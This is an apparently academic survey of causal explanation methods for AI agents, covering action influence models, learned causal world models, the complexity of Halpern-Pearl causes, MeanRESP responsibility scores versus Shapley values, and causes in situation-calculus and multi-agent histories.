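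A passenger who could also see the estimate on a screen would know every relevant factor, so no F-type answer could satisfy EX4. If they still didn't understand the lane change, they would need to learn something about how the car decides, such as how heavily it penalises collisions. Non-triviality would thus help to choose among the four types, a choice Nashed and colleagues otherwise leave to whoever uses the method. They note that a driver deciding whether to take over may need a different explanation than a passenger would, but their test for causes does not depend on who is asking.

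### Learning the equations

Many learning agents don't calculate values from known probabilities and rewards. In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions tend to lead to higher rewards, without modeling its environment. If its policy is a neural network, we can still change the input and see whether the action changes, as in the state-factor model, but we can't intervene on transition probabilities because the agent has no explicit ones.

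In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) learn a separate causal model, called an action influence model, while the agent trains. Each arrow in the model's graph is labelled with an action, and a variable has one equation for each action that affects it. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. The relevant part of the graph is as follows:

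| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | The number of workers affects the number of depots |
| Build barracks | The number of workers affects the number of barracks |
| Train a unit | The numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of units |
| Attack | The number of units, among other things, affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys |

A complete explanation of an action follows the arrows from the variable the action directly affects to the rewards. If the agent builds a supply depot, the explanation consists of the current numbers of supply depots, units, destroyed enemy units and destroyed enemy buildings.

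In a large graph, such a chain could overwhelm the listener. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the variable that the action directly affects, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. In the StarCraft example this removes nothing, because the chain is too short. Suppose recharging increases a delivery robot's battery level, which increases the robot's range, which increases the number of deliveries, which brings rewards. The minimally complete explanation would leave out the range.

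Madumal and colleagues explain why an agent did not do something else by comparing two causal chains. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model it would choose barracks under conditions that include having three. Everything else is the same, so the explanation includes only the difference in depots. The agent built a depot because it wanted more of them, with the goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

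These explanations use structural equations but don't follow Halpern and Pearl's definition. In an action influence model, the action is a label on an arrow and has no equation of its own, so nothing in the model can be a weak cause of it. The answer to a plain why-question mostly cites what the action leads to. Madumal and colleagues choose this form because psychologists have found that people explain actions largely by their goals. Minimality also means something different here. The robot's range is left out because of its place in the chain, whether or not the remaining facts would be enough without it. Madumal and colleagues explicitly assume no knowledge of what the listener knows, and leave this to future work.

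A person has to supply the graph, but the system learns the equations from data. It records the state, action, reward and next state at each step of training, then uses regression to estimate each equation from the steps on which the agent took the corresponding action. For example, it estimates how the number of depots depends on the number of workers using only the steps on which the agent built a depot.

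To check the equations, Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agent's next action in StarCraft II and five standard test problems. They compared the current value of each variable with the value its equation predicted for the next step, and guessed that the agent would take the action with the largest difference. With linear regression, these guesses were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well.

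Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the explanations are correct. The equations describe how actions affect the game, and inferring the agent's reasons from them requires assuming that it picks the action with the biggest impact. Agents can behave identically for different reasons, as the two versions of the recharge program did.

### Learning the graph as well

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes a system that builds the causal graph itself, so a person doesn't have to supply it. For each variable u at one step and each variable v at the next, the system draws an arrow from u to v if the two are statistically dependent given the values of all the other variables at the first step, including the action.

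Arrows run only from one time step to the next, so time determines their direction. The method also assumes that variables at the same step don't affect one another. Yu and colleagues prove that under this assumption their test leads to a sound graph. The system can revise the graph during training, as the agent explores and finds new relationships.

They illustrate the model with a vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and can go left, go right or suck up dirt. The cleaner's position affects whether the first square will be clean, so the general graph needs an arrow from the position to the square's later state. But this arrow matters only when the cleaner sucks. When it moves left, the first square will be clean if and only if it was clean already, so an explanation of moving left should omit the arrow.

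Learning a separate graph for each action would split up the data, and would be impossible with infinitely many actions. Yu and colleagues instead train one neural network for each variable at the next step, which gives each state variable i a weight that depends on the action:

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ·q)).

The network computes the vector q from the action and learns a vector kᵢ for each state variable. The sum covers all state variables with an arrow to the variable being predicted. The action gets the remaining weight, so the weights add up to 1. For any given action, the system keeps only the arrows whose weight exceeds a threshold. This turns the general graph into an action influence model, and it also works for continuous actions.

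To explain an action, the system simulates the most likely events over the next several steps, using the agent's policy to choose the later actions. It draws a copy of the variables for each step, with the arrows that matter for the action at that step, so the graph can change from one step to the next. The explanation is all the paths from the current state to the rewards that interest the user. The system can also start from an action that the agent didn't take.

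A chain that includes only the most likely events can omit the reason for an action. In Nashed and colleagues' grid, turning left at the fork most often leads to the goal worth −50, so such a chain would omit the goal worth 80 that makes the turn worthwhile.

The weights are not a test for causes either, because a variable just below the threshold is left out of the explanation even if changing it would have changed the outcome. However, the agent can use the same model to learn its policy, and Yu and colleagues report that it then performs almost as well as with a model in which everything may affect everything else. An explanation from this model describes what the agent learned from, whereas Madumal and colleagues' equations play no part in training. The listener can choose which rewards to hear about, but what they already know does not affect the explanation.

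## Computing and ranking the causes of an action

Yu and colleagues' weights are easy to compute because they replace the test for a weak cause, which requires a search. To show that a low battery is a weak cause of recharging, a program has to find a contingency, which is a choice of which other variables to change and what values to give them. If each of the n other variables has two possible values, the program can leave it alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which gives 3ⁿ possibilities. The delivery robot has two other variables and therefore 9 possibilities, while a robot with nineteen would have more than a billion.

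The program then has to check each promising contingency by applying every part of it separately, with the battery still low, and confirming that the robot still recharges. To establish an explanation, it has to repeat the whole test in every context in K where the facts hold, and then, for each smaller set of facts, find a context in which that set fails.

### How hard the search is

Eiter and Lukasiewicz measure the difficulty of these questions using the polynomial hierarchy, which arranges classes of problems in levels. NP, near the bottom, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that passes a quick check?" One level up, Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever else happens?" The test for a weak cause has this second form, because a contingency must exist under which the outcome survives every way of restoring other variables. Each further switch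 between "there is" and "for every" adds a level. Questions in the classes named Π start with "for every" instead of "there is".

Each question in the table is complete for its class, so it is at least as hard as any other question in the class. No known method answers any of them quickly in every case.

| Question | Variables with any number of values | Two-valued variables |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a weak cause, or an actual cause? | Σ₂ᴾ | NP |
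| Is this an explanation? | D₂ᴾ | Dᴾ |
| Do certain variables provide any explanation? | Σ₃ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Is this an explanation, if the listener is also unsure of the model? | Π₃ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |
| Is this an explanation, if a rule describes K? | Π₄ᴾ | Π₃ᴾ |

A problem in Dᴾ or D₂ᴾ involves checking that one condition holds and that another does not. Explanations fit this pattern because EX2 requires suitable contingencies to exist, while EX3 requires each smaller set of facts to lack such contingencies in some context.

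The last row matters for agents because K can easily contain over a million contexts, too many to list in practice. In the second row, the input lists every context in K, so a long list makes the problem look easier relative to the size of the input. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that checking an explanation becomes much harder if the input instead contains a short rule for deciding which contexts belong to K.

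These are all worst-case results for the original 2001 test. Eiter and Lukasiewicz remark that their proofs use artificial models that will hardly ever occur in practice.

### Trees and layers

The search is fast for some models. A program can first discard candidate facts with no causal path to the outcome, such as the lamp lighting up during charging. This takes time proportional to the model's size.

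The simplest fast case is a causal tree, in which a single path leads from the candidate cause to the outcome and other variables join it from the side. We can turn the robot's model into one by splitting its rule in two:

- BatteryTrip = Low and Near
- Recharge = BatteryTrip or Service

The path runs from Low to BatteryTrip to Recharge. Near and Service join it from the side.

The method works backwards from the outcome. For each variable on the path, it looks for settings of the side variables under which some values would prevent the outcome but the variable's actual value would not. It records those values and moves one step back. In (1,1,1), testing the low battery goes as follows:

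1. To prevent the outcome, Recharge must be 0.
2. With Service set to 0, BatteryTrip = 0 prevents recharging. Its actual value, 1, does not. The method records {0}.
3. With Near at 1, Low = 0 makes BatteryTrip 0. The actual value of Low, 1, does not. The method again records {0}.

The method has reached Low with a set that is not empty and does not contain the actual value, so Low = 1 is a weak cause. In (1,0,1), step 2 fails, because BatteryTrip is actually 0 and would itself prevent recharging if Service were 0. The low battery is therefore not a cause. (The original test did count it as a cause in this context, but only in the model without BatteryTrip.)

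Each step involves one variable on the path and its neighbours. If the number of side variables per step and the number of values per variable have fixed limits, the running time grows polynomially with the length of the path.

Layered graphs extend this idea to many paths. The modeller divides the variables into layers so that every arrow runs from one layer to the next, and the method passes sets of values back through whole layers. With fixed limits on layer size and the number of values, a program can find weak causes, explanations and partial explanations in polynomial time. It can also recognise a layered model in linear time. Eiter and Lukasiewicz show that these results carry over to the updated test with small adjustments. They expect the results to be most useful for models of actions over time, where each time step naturally forms a layer.

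Nashed and colleagues apply the layer method to planners. Their causal models of MDPs are layered, but the layers are not narrow, because the middle layer of the state-factor model contains a variable for every state, and 20 two-valued factors produce over a million states. The polynomial-time guarantee therefore doesn't help with large problems. Their worst-case bound includes 2^(3.5 × states × actions), which is 2¹⁴⁰ steps for 10 states and 4 actions. They stress that real problems are far easier than this bound suggests, because most actions lead to only a few states.

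They also suggest two ways to shrink the search:

- **Intervene on a rule instead of its consequences.** If a robot has the same chance of slipping wherever it is, the program can vary that one number and leave the many transition probabilities to follow from it. This can keep the result exact, though single transitions can then no longer be causes by themselves.
- **Limit the size of contingencies.** The program may miss some weak causes, but only those that need many other changes before they make a difference.

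### Responsibility

The second shortcut is easier to justify if causes that need large contingencies matter less. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of this in 2004. In the form that Nashed and colleagues use, the responsibility of a cause is

ρ = 1/(1 + |W|),

where |W| is the number of variables in the contingency. If several contingencies work, we take the smallest.

A but-for cause needs no contingency, so its responsibility is 1. In (1,1,0), this applies to both the low battery and the nearby dock. In (1,1,1), each of the three facts becomes a but-for cause only after one other change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the election won 17 to 2, seven of the winner's other supporters would have to switch before a single vote decided the result, so each of the 17 voters has a responsibility of 1/8.

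Eiter and Lukasiewicz define responsibility slightly differently, counting only variables whose values the contingency changes. Suzy's throw then has responsibility 1, because the contingency can hold BillyHits at its actual value. It would be 1/2 if we counted BillyHits. The two versions agree for the robot's factors, which don't affect one another, so holding one at its actual value has no effect.

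Because the possible scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a program can find the right one by repeatedly halving the range, checking each time whether some contingency with at most k changes would work. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, though each check may be hard.

Responsibility depends on the actual context, which the listener may not know. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages responsibility over the contexts that someone considers possible, after setting the candidate cause to its value in each context. With the probabilities used earlier for a listener who hasn't seen the robot recharge, the degree of blame for recharging is 0.37 for a low battery and 0.94 for a due service.

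### MeanRESP step by step

Responsibility produces many ties, as in (1,1,1). MeanRESP, the main algorithm of Nashed and colleagues, breaks some of them by also counting how many contingencies of a given size work. It adapts a score that Bertossi and colleagues devised in 2020 to explain the outputs of classifiers. For a candidate X, which may be one variable or several, it proceeds as follows:

1. Start with contingencies of size β = 0.
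2. List every set W of β other variables and every way of setting them. Let t be the number of these settings.
3. For each setting, leave X at its actual value and apply the contingency, including every part of it separately. If the action ever changes, reject the setting. This is condition AC2(b).
4. For each setting that remains, try every other value of X. Each value that changes the action adds 1/|D(X)| to a total σ, where |D(X)| is the number of values X can take. This is condition AC2(a).
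5. Compute ρ = σ/(t(1 + β)). If ρ is positive, X is a weak cause with this score. If it is 0, increase β by 1 and go back to step 2, until no variables are left to add.

In (1,1,1) with β = 0, charging the low battery changes nothing, because a service is due. With β = 1, the algorithm can set either Near or Service to 0 or 1, which gives four settings. The robot still recharges under all four, but charging the battery stops it only when Service = 0. So σ is 1/2, t is 4, and ρ = (1/2)/(4·2) = 1/16. The dock gets the same score.

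A due service scores 1/8, twice as much, because it makes the difference under two of its four settings: when the battery is charged and when no dock is near.

This ranking puts the best short answer, "a service was due", first. But the highest-scoring causes do not necessarily form a minimal explanation when listed together. A system that reported the top two facts would say that a service was due and the battery was low (or that a service was due and a dock was near), which is the kind of answer that EX3 rules out.

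Nashed and colleagues also describe variants. One continues through all contingency sizes instead of stopping at the first that works, and another doesn't divide by the number of values. They see no clear reason from first principles to prefer any of these.

### Sampling and its guarantees

The exact algorithm soon becomes too slow. With eight variables that take 20 values each, a single candidate has 21⁷ possible contingencies, or about 1.8 billion. The sampled version, Monte Carlo MeanRESP, draws candidates, contingencies and alternative values at random. It still checks every part of each contingency it draws, so the user normally limits the size of the contingencies.

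Nashed and colleagues prove that sampling produces no false positives. A candidate's score rises above 0 only if the algorithm has found a contingency and an alternative value that satisfy both parts of AC2, which is enough to show that the candidate is a weak cause.

It can produce false negatives, by failing to draw a contingency that works. After n samples, the chance of missing a cause with true score ρ is at most

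(1 − ρ)ⁿ.

Each successful sample contributes at most 1 to the average, so the chance of success per sample is at least the score ρ. A cause with a score of 0.3 has at most a 3% chance of being missed by ten samples. For a score of 0.01, it takes 299 samples to bring the bound below 5%.

Estimating a cause's score takes longer than finding the cause. With n samples and k variables outside the candidate, the probability that the estimate differs from the true score ρ by √(ερ) or more is at most 2e^(−εn/3k), where ε sets the size of the error. For a cause with a score of 0.5 and seven other variables, five samples give a more than 95% chance of finding the cause. By this bound, it takes almost 3,900 samples to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true score.

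In one example, where the variables are political issues such as education spending, the two most important causes were ranked correctly after 10 samples and the top five after 95. With the simulated spacecraft Lunar Lander, the estimated scores quickly came close to the exact ones, but the ranking took longer to settle because small errors can swap causes with similar scores.

These guarantees rest on several assumptions:

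- The samples must be independent, and the score must be an average over the same distribution that they come from.
- The limit on size must leave room for a contingency that works. If a cause needs three other changes and the limit is two, no number of samples will find it.
- The bound applies to one candidate at a time. If the algorithm also draws the candidates at random, it can't detect a cause that it never draws.
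- The model must have no relevant variables between the candidates and the action.

The last of these also affects the exact algorithm. Halpern and Pearl's test restores intermediate variables to their actual values, but MeanRESP only measures how the action changes when the inputs change. The robot program that checks the maintenance calendar first has the same policy as the original program, so in (1,1,1) MeanRESP gives the low battery a score of 1/16 in both, although it is a cause only in the original. This is a false positive if the calendar-first model is the right one. "No false positives" therefore means that the algorithm is correct about the policy as a function of its inputs, but not necessarily about the mechanism inside.

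Nashed and colleagues compared running times on an ordinary laptop, using versions of Lunar Lander with up to eight variables and up to 20 values for each. They tested only single variables as causes, which favours the exact algorithm, and counted the sampled version as finished only once its total error had fallen below 0.01 and stayed there. Even so, sampling remained efficient as the problems grew, while the exact version's running time rose so steeply that the time axis of the graph for two to eight variables extends to ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

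### The robot on a grid

A case study by Nashed and colleagues gives example scores for a planner. The grid robot described earlier reaches the fork with three steps remaining before it breaks down, and turns left. The rewards at its four goals, R₁ to R₄, are 80, −50, −40 and 100, and the algorithm may set any of them to a value between −100 and 100.

| Reward for a repair | Action | Rewards that are causes |
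|---|---|---|
| −1 | Left | R₃ (0.55), R₁ (0.30) |
| 2 | Left | R₃ (0.55) |

In the first case, R₂ has too weak an effect to be a cause, and R₄ is already at its maximum. In the second, the robot plans to collect the repair reward repeatedly and will never visit goal 1, so R₁ no longer matters.

The designer presumably wanted the robot to reach goals. The sensible robot and the one stuck in a loop both turn left, so the move doesn't reveal a problem. The list of causes does, because R₁ should be on it but is missing, though the designer has to notice the omission. The top cause and its score are the same for both robots, so a system that reported only the most important cause would not distinguish them.

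The score of a transition probability seems to reflect the share of its possible values that would change the action. In another scenario, both goals on the left are worth 80 and those on the right are worth 70 and 100, but a right turn has only a 1% chance of leading to the better one. This probability is the only cause of turning left, with a score of 0.66. If we ignore the small cost of each step, a right turn would be better if the probability p satisfied 70(1 − p) + 100p > 80, or p > 1/3. About two-thirds of the possible values would therefore change the action, which fits the score.

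A high score can mean that many values of a variable would have changed the action, even if all of those values are unlikely. The score also depends on the range the modeller allows for the variable. If R₃ could go no higher than −30, for example, far fewer of its values could make the robot go right.

The same factor can also matter more in some states than in others. The robot's position has a score of 0.26 one square before the fork and 0.60 at the fork. In a state with two steps left before a breakdown, the remaining time has the highest score, 0.85.

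### Comparison with Shapley values

The usual scores for explaining machine-learning models are Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here, the members are the n variables and the winnings are the agent's action. The Shapley value of variable i is

(1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / N_S,

where the sum covers every set S of other variables and N_S is the number of such sets with the same size as S. We can take v(S) to be the probability that the agent acts as it did if the variables in S keep their actual values and the rest take random ones.

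Nashed and colleagues show that the two scores are closely related. Draw a random contingency of size β. Let a be 1 if the action stays the same under the contingency and 0 if it changes. Let b be the same, but after also giving the candidate a random value. The Shapley value is the average of a − b. If MeanRESP covers contingencies of all sizes, its score is the average of

a(a − b)/(1 + β).

It therefore differs in two ways. It gives less weight to large contingencies, and it ignores those that change the action by themselves.

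From this they conclude that the Shapley value of a single variable is never below its responsibility. They overlook cases where a is 0 and b is 1, which lower the Shapley value but leave the responsibility unchanged. The robot is a counterexample. The table gives its scores if all values of its factors are equally likely, using the version of MeanRESP that stops at the first size that works.

| Context | Fact | 1/(1 + \|W\|) | MeanRESP | Shapley value |
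|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Low = 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| (1,1,1) | Near = 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/12 |
| (1,1,1) | Service = 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 5/24 |
| (1,1,0) | Low = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| (1,1,0) | Near = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/24 |
| (1,1,0) | Service = 0 | 0 | 0 | −5/24 |

In the last row, the lack of a service has a responsibility of 0 and a negative Shapley value. Not needing a service makes recharging less likely on average, so it counts against the action. It can't be a cause, because a due service would never have stopped the robot from recharging. (The low battery in (1,1,0) also breaks the rule, but only because this version of MeanRESP stops early. Averaged over all sizes, its score would be 2/9, which is below 7/24.)

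To see how much the choice of score matters, Nashed and colleagues took 60 states from each of four environments: highway driving, Lunar Lander, a taxi game and blackjack. They scored the state factors in three ways: with Shapley values, with MeanRESP using the original test for a weak cause, and with MeanRESP using the updated test. The table gives the correlation between each pair of scores. The number in brackets is the average number of variables that appear on only one of the pair's two lists of top variables.

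| Environment | Length of list | Original and updated | Original and Shapley | Updated and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 7 | 0.80 (1.90) | 0.75 (2.63) | 0.62 (2.73) |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.88 (0.77) | 0.62 (1.15) |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.39 (0.53) | 0.71 (0.27) | 0.41 (0.60) |
| Blackjack | 1 | 0.66 (0.27) | 0.60 (0.35) | 0.68 (0.08) |

Overall, the contents of the lists differed by about 10 to 20%. Replacing one variable with another counts as a difference of 2, so the lists of seven for highway driving typically differed by one variable or slightly more. Some of this difference may be noise, since the MeanRESP scores came from 1,000 samples and Nashed and colleagues found that the scores stabilized after about 2,000.

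### When two definitions disagree

In Lunar Lander and the taxi game, the original version of MeanRESP correlated better with Shapley values than with the updated version, even though both versions use definitions of a weak cause that Halpern and Pearl proposed.

The two versions differ, for example, in the context (1,0,1), where the low battery is a cause only under the original test. The service scores 1/2 under both versions, but the low battery scores 1/24 under the original and 0 under the updated one.

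The two tests differ only in whether they check parts of a contingency separately. A contingency with a single change has no smaller part to check, apart from making no change. For state factors that don't affect one another, the tests can therefore disagree only about causes that need at least two other changes, and these causes have a responsibility of at most 1/3. This helps explain why the scores were nearly the same under both tests, even where the rankings differed. The disputed causes have low scores, but a list of fixed length may have to include some of them, and a small change in score can alter their order.

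A system could avoid many of these disputes by reporting only causes with a responsibility of at least 1/2, however many there are, instead of always reporting the top four or seven. It would then give the same list under both tests, but it would report nothing when every cause needs two or more other changes.

Halpern and Pearl adopted the updated test to exclude facts like the low battery in (1,0,1), so a variable that appears only under the original test is likely to be a similar mistake.

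Nashed and colleagues leave out the modified definition of 2015. It would change the lists more, because its causes in (1,1,1) are pairs of facts, which a ranking of single variables can't express. MeanRESP can also score pairs, but the number of candidates then grows quickly, and the system needs a way to compare a pair with a single fact.

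## Explaining an outcome by the actions that led to it

An owner who finds a parcel broken may want to know which of the robot's actions broke it. The actions are now the possible causes, and the explanandum is a later state of the world. The answer can help a planner avoid the same failure. If several agents took part, it can also help people decide who was responsible.

Finzi and Lukasiewicz handle such questions with structural models in which every variable has a time. Other researchers use the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history consisting of the initial state and the list of actions since then. The modeller specifies when each action is possible and which actions make each changeable property true or false.

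### The decisive action and the steps before it

Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski defined causes for such histories in 2018. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, restate the definition so that they can also use it to describe what an agent knows. It has two parts:

- The primary cause is the action that made the outcome true for the rest of the history. The outcome was false just before this action and true at every point after it.
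- To find indirect causes, we take "the primary cause was possible and would produce the outcome" as a new outcome. We then look for its causes in the earlier part of the history, and repeat this until we reach a requirement that was already true at the start.

In Khan and Lespérance's example, a robot with a single gripper is holding block 1. Quenching a block (cooling it rapidly) makes it fragile, and a fragile block breaks when the robot drops it. No block is fragile at the start.

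| Time | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drop block 1 | The gripper is empty |
| 1 | Quench block 1 | Block 1 is fragile |
| 2 | Quench block 2 | Block 2 is fragile |
| 3 | Pick up block 1 | The robot is holding block 1 |
| 4 | Drop block 1 | Block 1 breaks |

To find out why block 1 is broken, we work backwards:

1. The block breaks at time 4, so the last drop is the primary cause.
2. For that drop to break the block, the robot must be holding it and it must be fragile. Both are true only once the robot picks it up at time 3, so picking it up is an indirect cause.
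3. For picking it up to have this result, the gripper must be empty and the block fragile. Quenching block 1 completes this requirement at time 1, so it is a cause too.
4. For quenching to have this result, the gripper must be empty. The first drop emptied it, so the first drop is also a cause.

The method doesn't need to search for contingencies such as quenching block 2, because it uses only what happened and what each action required.

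The first drop may not belong on the list. If the robot had kept hold of block 1 and quenched it in the gripper, dropping it at the end would still have broken it. The definition includes the first drop because it keeps the rest of the history unchanged, and the robot can't pick up a block it is already holding.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) gives an example with an even odder result. A power plant's cooling system fails, engineers repair it, and it fails again. The repair is then a cause of the system being out of order, because only a working system can fail, and so is the first failure, because only a failed system can be repaired.

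### Preempted actions

Suppose a robot picks up block C and then block D, and we ask why it is holding at least one of them. Picking up C is the primary cause, and it preempts picking up D as the cause. But it fails the but-for test, because without it the robot would still be holding D.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, keep the but-for test and accept a different answer. They remove an opening stretch of the history, skip any later actions that are no longer possible, and check whether the outcome still happens. The cause is the shortest opening stretch that makes the outcome true from then on and whose removal prevents the outcome. In this example, that stretch contains both pickups. Liu and Belle acknowledge that their definition ignores the order of competing events and includes all of them. It also includes irrelevant actions that come first.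 If the robot picks up D, picks up C and then breaks C by dropping it, picking up D is part of the cause of the breakage.

Khan and colleagues instead keep the primary cause and change the test. They replace the cause, and every action it preempted, with an action that does nothing, and then check whether the outcome still happens.

Finding the preempted actions is harder when the world changes continuously. In the main example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. Its temperature rises by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened.

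| Time in seconds | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 | Someone measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 | Someone repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The temperature reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last event before that is the radiation measurement, which does not affect the temperature. Khan and colleagues therefore first identify the condition that was raising the temperature when it passed the threshold. In this case, both the pipe and the cooling system had failed. They then take the event that brought about this condition, the failure of the cooling system, as the primary cause.

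The but-for test gives the same result here. With only the ruptured pipe, the temperature would have been 685 degrees at 26 seconds. But suppose nobody measures the radiation until 40 seconds, and nobody repairs the pipe before then. The pipe alone would then have raised the temperature to 1,175 degrees, so the cooling failure is no longer a but-for cause. The cooling failure preempted the rupture, even though the rupture happened ten seconds earlier. This could not happen if every event took effect immediately, because the earlier event would already have produced the outcome.

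The new test proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the cooling failure with an action that does nothing.
2. Find the primary cause of the outcome in this altered history. It is the rupture, so replace that too.
3. Repeat until the outcome no longer has a primary cause. Here the temperature now stays at −50 degrees.

Khan and colleagues prove that if an outcome has a primary cause, this process leads to exactly one "defused" history. The outcome does not happen in that history, provided that nothing was affecting the temperature at the start and the remaining actions are still possible. The first condition matters because the outcome may have no primary cause if the pipe was already broken at the start. The second matters if someone repairs the pipe, since nobody can repair a pipe that never ruptured.

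The test confirms that the cooling failure mattered, but not that it mattered more than the rupture. If we remove the rupture first, we then have to remove the cooling failure too, and we end up with the same defused history. The definition picks out the cooling failure only because it came second. If the two events had happened in the opposite order, the rupture would have been the primary cause.

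### Certain and possible causes

So far each action has had a known result. Often an agent knows what it did but not exactly what happened as a consequence. In 2024 Maryam Rostamigiv and colleagues introduced two kinds of cause for such cases, which Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, develop further:

- An action **certainly causes** an outcome if it is a cause in every possible course of events in which the outcome happens.
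- An action **possibly causes** an outcome if it is a cause in at least one of them.

They consider a robot that sends a message from location 0 and then moves to locations 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Locations 1 and 2 are risky, and each time the robot enters one of them it may become vulnerable to interference. Once vulnerable, it stays vulnerable. At the end, the robot is vulnerable but doesn't know where this happened. There are three possibilities:

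| Entering location 1 | Entering location 2 | Causes of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Moving to 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | Moving to 1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | Moving to 2; moving to 1 |

In the last row, moving to 1 is an indirect cause, because the robot could not have moved from 1 to 2 without first reaching 1. Moving to 1 is therefore a certain cause, and moving to 2 is only a possible one. Sending the message and moving to 3 are not possible causes. The robot has already observed that it is vulnerable, so the definitions exclude the fourth possibility, in which both moves are harmless.

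"Certainly causes" is close to EX2, which requires an explanation to be a weak cause in every context in K where it holds. If K contains the three possibilities in the table, EX1 is satisfied because the robot is vulnerable in all of them. The robot performed the same actions in each, so under EX2 any action cited as an explanation must be a weak cause in all three. The main difference is that EX2 uses the Halpern-Pearl test for a weak cause, while "certainly causes" is determined by working backwards through the history.

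The robot knows what it did, however, so under the non-triviality condition (EX4) none of its actions can explain to the robot why it is vulnerable. They might explain this to an owner who doesn't know the route.

Even an action that is certain to be a cause may not guarantee the outcome. If each risky move has an even chance of being harmful, the robot gets through safely a quarter of the time. Moving to 1 therefore fails Halpern's later requirement that the outcome be guaranteed if K includes the fourth possibility.

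With the same odds, the three rows of the table are equally likely, so the probability that moving to 2 was a cause is 1/3. The label "possibly causes" would still apply if this probability were one in a million. Halpern and Pearl's partial explanations distinguish these cases by giving each explanation a probability of being a cause.

Each action with an uncertain result multiplies the number of possible courses of events, so there are soon too many to check. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv avoid listing them by extending regression, a standard technique that turns a question about the end of a plan into an equivalent question about the state before its last action. Repeating this step reduces a question about certain or possible causes to one about the initial state.

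They count only the agent's actions as causes, not the environment's responses, because they doubt that it makes sense to hold nature responsible. Finzi and Lukasiewicz similarly treat chance events as exogenous. Leaving out the environment's responses limits the answer, since the owner would learn more from "the second move turned out to be harmful" than from "the robot moved to location 2".

### Several agents

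When several agents act, one agent's action may be a response to another's. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study causes in an extension of the MDP in which several agents act at the same time and each sees only part of the state. Each agent has an information state, on which it bases its decisions.

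They turn this model into a structural one by giving every state, observation, information state and action its own equation. For example, the action of agent i at time t is

Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, Uᵢ,ₜ),

where Iᵢ,ₜ is the agent's information state and Uᵢ,ₜ is exogenous noise. An intervention on one agent's action leaves all the noise as it was, and the other agents then respond according to their policies.

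The probabilities in the original model do not fully determine what would have happened after such an intervention. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of arriving on time on each of two roads, and it takes one and arrives late. It would have been late on the other road too if the same traffic affects both, but on time if traffic on one road always means that the other is clear. The probabilities are the same in both models, but the choice of road caused the delay only in the second. For their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues choose a type of model that rules out one kind of unintuitive answer.

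They propose two properties that a definition of cause should have and motivate each with a story about an assassin. In the first story, the assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always takes the second if the water is not yet poisoned. He poisons it at the first opportunity and does nothing at the second, and the victim dies.

If we change only the first action, the assassin poisons the water later and the victim still dies. Under the but-for test, poisoning the water the first time and not poisoning it the second time therefore form a cause together. But leaving the water alone the second time hardly contributed to the death. The assassin left it alone only because it was already poisoned.

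**Counterfactual eligibility** excludes this answer. It allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the altered history as in the actual one. In the altered history, the assassin would have found the water unpoisoned at the second opportunity, so the second action can only be part of the contingency. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the right answer here because it holds the second action fixed and counts the first as the cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this definition violates counterfactual eligibility in other cases.

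In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote into either the water or the wine. The assassin sees which one and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim survives if we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

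**Actual cause-witness minimality** excludes this answer by applying minimality to the cause and the contingency together, whereas AC3 applies it only to the cause. The assassin's choice is a cause without any contingency. The bodyguard's choice is a cause only with the assassin's choice as a contingency, which makes the combination larger than necessary. Normality doesn't solve the problem, because if we rule out worlds in which the assassin poisons a drink that contains the antidote, even the assassin's choice is no longer a cause.

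Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition has both properties. It takes a minimal set of actions that passes the but-for test and divides the set in two. The cause consists of the actions for which the agent's information would have been the same, and the contingency consists of the rest.

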